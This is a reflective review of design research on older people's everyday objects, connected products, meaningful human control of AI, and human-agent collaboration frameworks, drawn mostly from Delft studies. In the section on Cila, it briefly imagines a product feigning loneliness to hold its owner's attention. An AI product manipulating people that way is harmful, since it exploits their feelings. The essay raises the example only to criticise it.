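The largest of these projects, Resourceful Ageing, ran from 2016 to 2018 and involved designers, computer scientists and social scientists from three Dutch universities and Philips. It began with a complaint similar to the one about thermostats, that "foolproof" technology takes decisions away from older people. *Design for Resourceful Ageing* (Giaccardi, Kuijer and Neven, 2016) made this complaint and proposed "re-delegating" ethical decisions to the point of use.

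The team invited five households of people aged 65 to 78. Participants spent a week noting the objects they used most, then helped choose which ones would carry sensors. These included ordinary objects such as fridges, chairs and remote controls, as well as participants' own inventions, such as a rope for pulling oneself up the stairs and a "spider stick", a broomstick with double-sided tape on the end. Giaccardi reports that the team collected 133 MB of data from three of the homes over two months.

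Published counts of the objects differ. Giaccardi's chapter gives eight per household and 32 in all, but eight in each of five homes would make 40. The total of 32 may cover only four homes, because the project's book, *Resourceful Ageing* (Giaccardi and Nicenboim, 2023), reports that one participant withdrew after the first interview. However, the book's own table lists only 26 objects in the remaining four homes. Zhang and Hung (2018), who analysed the data in *Using Topic Models to Mine Everyday Object Usage Routines*, list 17 in the three homes that produced usable results.

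Zhang and Hung also describe a little over two weeks of continuous recording in those homes. They say the team first tried the system in two other homes, where sensors disconnected and batteries ran out. That makes five homes, which is hard to reconcile with the early withdrawal. The two months in the chapter may cover several homes one after another. Either way, the analysis used much less material than a reader would expect from "32 objects over two months".

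Zhang and Hung used a topic model, a statistical technique for finding themes in text. It groups words that tend to occur in the same documents into topics and describes each document as a mixture of topics. Zhang and Hung treated each day as a document and each movement of an object as a word. A word *w* = [*ID*, *t*] combined the object's identity with the hour, so the fridge at nine in the morning and at seven in the evening were different words. An object that moved for longer produced more words. Each topic was a possible routine, a set of objects likely to move at certain hours.

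Zhang and Hung chose ten topics by a rule of thumb, because two weeks gave too few days for the usual method of checking which number of topics best predicts new data. In one home, two of the ten topics came out identical. Another topic in that home put a knitting needle, a tablet and several kitchen objects in the same hour. The tablet might have been showing a recipe, but they could not explain the needle and said it might be a coincidence. They concluded that machine learning could find routines but was "not sufficient" to identify resourcefulness, the creative use of things that the project was meant to study.

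Nearly a year after collecting the data, the team showed the residents the patterns. Ida's fridge hardly moved around dinner time. When the researchers asked why, she told them, with some embarrassment, that she ate at her daughter's or microwaved a meal. In Maria's home, the fridge and the remote control moved during the same hour in the morning. She explained, with apparent pride, that the family had breakfast on the couch, where the light was better and the grandchildren could spill things because the couch was old.

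The patterns helped the researchers ask good questions, and the residents explained what the patterns meant. These questions may not have required machine learning, since a simple chart of when the fridge door moved might have prompted the one about dinner. The team also did not compare these interviews with similar ones held without data. Some new examples came up just from talking, such as a clever way to get the coin out of a shopping cart with weak fingers. Zhang and Hung write in the project book that finding more meaningful patterns would require data from far more people over months or years.

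Ida's embarrassment also matters. The team wanted to get away from monitoring older people, yet their sensors picked up something she might have preferred to keep to herself. She had agreed to take part and could explain herself to a sympathetic researcher, but a commercial version might send the same pattern to her family or her insurer.

The project's early concept, Cùes, was still based on an assumption of cognitive decline and warned people when they left something behind. The later Connected Resources were small devices that people could combine as they liked. In one scenario, a woman with mild hearing loss who is expecting a delivery sets one device to light up when another detects a sound, so she delegates the listening but still decides what to listen for.

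Ida had worked out something similar without any electronics. She shares a newspaper with her daughter and takes it to her every afternoon. If it doesn't arrive, her daughter knows that something may be wrong.

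## Later frameworks for designing AI

The devices in Connected Resources would have kept changing after an older person took them home. In her 2020 chapter, Giaccardi describes software that learns from how people combine the devices. The designer therefore had to decide what to fix in advance and what to leave open for the algorithm. She concludes that such products continue to take part in their own design and that designers should treat them as partners.

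### Things as partners in design

Giaccardi's argument starts from the claim that things now make things. For example, software generates playlists and arranges smart contracts, which are agreements that a program carries out automatically. By "thing" she means an object together with the people and other objects connected with it, and how they relate to it. The claim is less surprising if people are already part of the thing.

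MakeDo, a concept that Tal Amram developed from the study of hobby makers, illustrates Giaccardi's idea. Someone builds a stool from a recipe shared online and fits it with small sensors. The sensors send data back to the recipe, so other makers can compare versions by how stable they are, or even by how many jokes people seem to tell around them. Software could then work out which design choices affect how people use the stool. The sensors would keep collecting evidence about the design while the stool was in use, but people would still decide what to measure and whether a wobble mattered.

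Giaccardi distinguishes this partnership from collaboration on a goal that people have already fixed, because data from things can lead designers to question the goal. The Taipei scooters illustrate both the appeal and the risk. After learning that riders value physical closeness, the designer Wen-Wei Chang proposed a dashboard pointer that recommends the speed at which a scooter will meet more red lights. The scooter would then brake hard more often, pressing its riders together. An engineer concerned only with saving energy would never have thought of this. The idea is speculative and playful, but someone would still have to reject it as unsafe before it reached a real scooter.

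Giaccardi and Redström argue that human-centred design, which starts from users' needs and intentions, misses much of this. Industrial designers used prototypes to get a product right before a factory copied it. Connected products are never finished in this way, because companies update their software, sometimes daily, and some products also learn while people use them. Human-centred methods also tend to picture one person using one tool, as in Heidegger's example of the hammer. The owner of an Apple Watch sees a device that helps with a diet, but the watch may also be part of preventive care and an insurer's business. A smooth interface hides those connections, so designers trying to care for users end up concealing what the product does.

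The point about hidden connections is convincing. The point about products that never stop changing combines two different situations. When a company releases new software every day, its engineers are still designing the product, and anyone who objects to a change can in principle ask them about it. When a product changes its behaviour by learning from a household, it may do something that nobody chose. Ordinary human-centred methods can still help in both cases if designers keep using them after the sale. In the Dutch study, home visits and interviews uncovered the noisy fans and the cold shower.

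Neither of these 2020 texts cites *Products as Agents*, but both use the idea of co-performance and cite earlier work by Giaccardi, Cila and others on things as "co-ethnographers". *Histories and futures of research through design* (Giaccardi, 2019) describes three shifts in design practice: the inclusion of things as partners, co-creation that can happen at any time, and less stable forms of value. These texts document shared authors and terms. A thing that goes on designing after it is sold also closely resembles the Creator of 2017, but that link is only plausible.

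### Meaningful human control

Someone still has to answer for what a product does if it keeps changing after the sale. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem for AI systems in general. Giaccardi is the eighth of its 13 authors, all from Delft. Five of them share first authorship, including Maria Luce Lupetti, who wrote the Amsterdam story with Smit and Cila.

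The term comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where people feared that nobody could properly be held responsible for what a machine did. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven later gave it two conditions. "Tracking" means that a system responds to people's relevant moral reasons, much as the mercury in a thermometer responds to temperature but not to humidity. "Tracing" means that at least one person who designs or deals with the system understands both how it works and what is morally at stake. The Delft team, which included van den Hoven, thought engineers needed something more concrete and derived four properties by brainstorming across their disciplines.

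One of their two cases is an invented hiring system. Applicants record answers to set questions on video. A program scores their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice for traits such as creativity and conscientiousness. It learned to do this from current employees' interviews and annual evaluations. The employer sets a pass mark, and the system lists who passes. Applicants never see their scores, and neither they nor the employer gets an explanation. The employer hopes to save money and hire a more diverse staff.

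The car industry uses "operational design domain" for the conditions, such as types of road and weather, in which an automated vehicle can drive itself. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose a "moral operational design domain", which adds moral limits, because a tool can be used in ways it ought not to be, as when a hammer is used as a weapon. For the hiring system, the employer's reasons might include reducing discrimination, and the applicants' reasons might include control over how they present themselves. Writing these down could reveal that a program that learns from the people a company already rewards may well favour applicants who resemble them. The employer might even conclude that AI should not do this job at all, which Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expressly allow.

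People and software need **compatible representations** of the task and of each other's limits. In a video job interview, for example, an employer may think of creativity as finding a way round an awkward problem, while the program rates it by matching a pattern of faces, words and voices that went with good evaluations. Applicants have to perform for the camera without knowing either definition.

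In this framework, nobody should carry responsibility for something they have no authority to control, or hold authority that they lack the ability to use (responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability). A manager who has the final say but only signs the program's list has authority without much ability, as does a driver whom an automated car alerts at the last second. Software can also have ability and authority, but responsibility is a "human-only quality" that belongs to people such as engineers, operators, users and managers.

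The system's actions must be linked to human decisions in both directions. Whoever sets the pass mark for applications should realize at the time that it is a moral decision. An investigator should also be able to trace a rejected application back to the decisions that led to it, including who chose the training data. The paper therefore recommends logging such decisions, but acknowledges that this gets difficult when many people and devices have contributed to one result.

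The hiring system would do badly on most of these properties. The team treats each property as a matter of degree and considers all four necessary but not sufficient. It leaves the question of how much of each a system needs to careful study of the particular case, and it did not test the properties on a working system. Control also does not guarantee decency, since an employer with excellent control could discriminate on purpose.

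The 2017 advice was for designers to take responsibility and for users to be able to override the product. Here the user is the employer, who can already overrule the list, but that helps a rejected applicant only if someone at the company looks at the application again. The property of ability and authority explains why such an override may help little, since the manager has no stated reasons to examine and may not have time. The logged decisions also address the gap left by the conflicting blinds, where no single designer was to blame, although the three manufacturers would have to agree to compare their records.

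Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues do not cite *Products as Agents*, so their reference list gives no evidence that their framework developed from the 2017 advice, even though it looks as if it did. They cite Giaccardi and Redström once, for the point that design can overlap with use. Most of the framework comes from the philosophy of responsibility and from engineering.

*Human-controllable AI* (2025), a chapter on the same subject, still uses the concept. It argues that accountability becomes clearer if people can prove that they met reasonable obligations to control the system at the critical stage. This would help a company work out its duties, but it would help a rejected applicant less, because proof that a manager followed the procedure does not show that the decision was fair.

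### Cila's framework for collaboration

*Designing Human-Agent Collaborations* (Cila, 2022), by the first author of the 2017 paper, is the only later work clearly documented as drawing on it. Cila cites the 2017 paper for her definition of an agent as an artefact that can sense, act on its own on the data it collects, communicate, learn and evolve. She does not use the three roles, and a pure Collector would not strictly fit the definition.

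She also replaces the single scale of agency with a more useful scheme from robotics that rates autonomy separately for sensing, planning and acting. Packbot, a military robot that searches for bombs, can move away from an obstacle by itself but may need a person to notice the obstacle first. A designer can use this scheme to describe the Nest and the Addicted Toaster without deciding which has more agency overall. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues likewise reject a single ordered scale of autonomy, partly because it ignores context.

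The framework comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who in 1992 set out what makes an activity shared. Cila illustrates his account with the example of two flatmates cleaning their living room together. She takes commitment, responsiveness and support from it and turns them into 11 questions for designers.

Commitment means that each flatmate intends to clean together with the other and that their plans fit. If Bob secretly adds a chemical cleaner to the bucket, knowing that John wants an ecological one, they are not cooperating in Bratman's sense, even if the floor gets clean. For an agent, Cila asks whether users can see its intentions and rules, and which task it should have. A mother-in-law might ask a shared voice assistant where her daughter-in-law is, and the household should know beforehand how it will answer. Cila wants agents' tasks to add to human skills. She doubts the value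 of the robots that recited distancing rules in supermarkets during the pandemic, since a sign would have worked as well.

Responsiveness happens during the work, as when Bob waits to vacuum until John finishes dusting. Seven of the 11 questions are about responsiveness, covering how much autonomy an agent should have, when it may interrupt, how it explains itself and how it and its user can keep track of each other. Cila's examples include Tariff Agent, a program that finds the cheapest electricity tariff for the next day. Users could let it switch tariffs by itself or only make suggestions. They overestimated how clever its predictions were, even though the home page explained the method.

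She also cites Yang and Newman, who studied people living with the Nest and proposed letting users mark unusual data so that the thermostat does not learn from it. This goes further than an override, because a family with a sick child could turn up the heating for a night without the thermostat learning to keep the house that warm all the time.

Support means each flatmate is prepared to help the other if the burden is reasonable. An agent therefore has to offer help at the right moment and ask for it effectively. In one experiment, a robot looking for a team member in a pink hat asked passers-by for help and succeeded 83% of the time. In another, people in an office helped a robot even when it meant interrupting meetings and phone calls. Cila takes such results to mean that people are willing to help. But Bratman's condition is that the burden be reasonable, and a robot that draws people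 out of meetings may have moved some of its work onto them.

The paper is a literature review organized around a philosophical theory, and Cila had not yet used its questions in a design project. It considers only one person and one agent, so it does not directly cover the conflict between the coffee machine and the thermostat.

A bigger difficulty is that Bratman's account depends on intentions. Cila does not expect agents to collaborate exactly as people do, but she writes that users need assurance that an agent bears both task and moral responsibility. That conflicts with the Delft team's view that only people can be responsible. She also insists on human oversight and cites van den Hoven's argument that users have a duty to check whether a system lets them do what they ought to do. Users therefore have more to do than in the 2017 paper.

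Cila accepts that a machine's apparent beliefs and desires are an illusion, and notes that "tricks" can make the illusion last. Joggobot, a drone that accompanies runners, twitches in the air to signal that they should start or speed up. This seems harmless because the movement has a plain meaning. A product that acted lonely to keep its owner's attention would be more like Bob and his bucket. One of the studies she reviews suggests that acting lonely might not even work, because people found a robot's behaviour less desirable when the robot said it needed company or entertainment.

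### Participation and the people who answer for AI

Giaccardi has meanwhile developed the idea of participation further. In *The making(s) of more-than-human design*, Giaccardi, Redström and Nicenboim (2025) introduce a journal issue whose contributors write about tomatoes, mosses and gut microbes as well as smart homes. They point out that designers have traditionally invited people to take part either to use their knowledge or to respect their right to a say in what affects them. As in the 2020 article, they play down rights for AI, and they connect its participation more with recognizing how the world keeps reshaping itself. They do not cite the 2017 paper either.

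Giaccardi and colleagues write that some technologies now act so far beyond anything people have lived with that "use" may be a misleading word for the relationship. Their everyday examples are programs that trade stocks or process insurance claims and job applications, which suggests that software has come closer to the Creator role than household objects that rebuild themselves have. Smit has continued to work on connected products, and his 2025 collection deals with things that contain generative AI.

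Treating AI as a participant can widen what designers notice. In the same journal issue, Seda Özçetin and Heather Wiltse examine the terms of service for connected devices. They focus on the network of companies and data behind the product rather than on what the user wants at that moment. A designer who did the same for the hiring system would soon ask who else receives the videos.

Verena Fuchsberger and Christopher Frauenberger, also in that issue, argue that people and machines share responsibility and that no actor, human or not, can withdraw from it. Giaccardi and colleagues quote this argument and say it has considerable implications for design. It is hard to reconcile with the paper on meaningful human control, which Giaccardi also co-wrote. In its favour, a manager who accepted it could not just say that the program was partly responsible and leave it at that. But it is unclear what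 a hiring program would do differently if it did withdraw from responsibility.

Giaccardi and Redström give a partial reply in their 2020 article. They accept that society needs regulation and control mechanisms, and add that designers must also anticipate problems. They then borrow Karen Barad's idea of responsibility as an ability to respond. One of their examples of things that respond to each other is a cash machine, which checks an account's balance before turning some of it into banknotes. But if the machine debits the account and no notes come out, the customer needs someone at the bank with the authority to put the money back.

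The two authors come closer to accountability when they ask designers to make delegated decisions explicit and open to challenge. For the hiring system, that could mean telling applicants who set the pass mark and how to dispute a score. They leave open who would have to respond to a dispute. Designers can reasonably treat the program as a participant while working out how a rejection happened, as long as a named person is responsible for reopening the application.

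Giaccardi's own group in Milan, Design Intelligences, lists Anthropic's AI model as an "AI Research Assistant" on an undated profile page titled *Claude*. The page calls Claude a "digital co-researcher" that helps with writing, ideas and scenarios. It includes a first-person motto for Claude and credits it with taking part in rethinking responsibility. The page names Anthropic as the developer but does not explain who in the group checks Claude's contributions or is responsible for mistakes in them.
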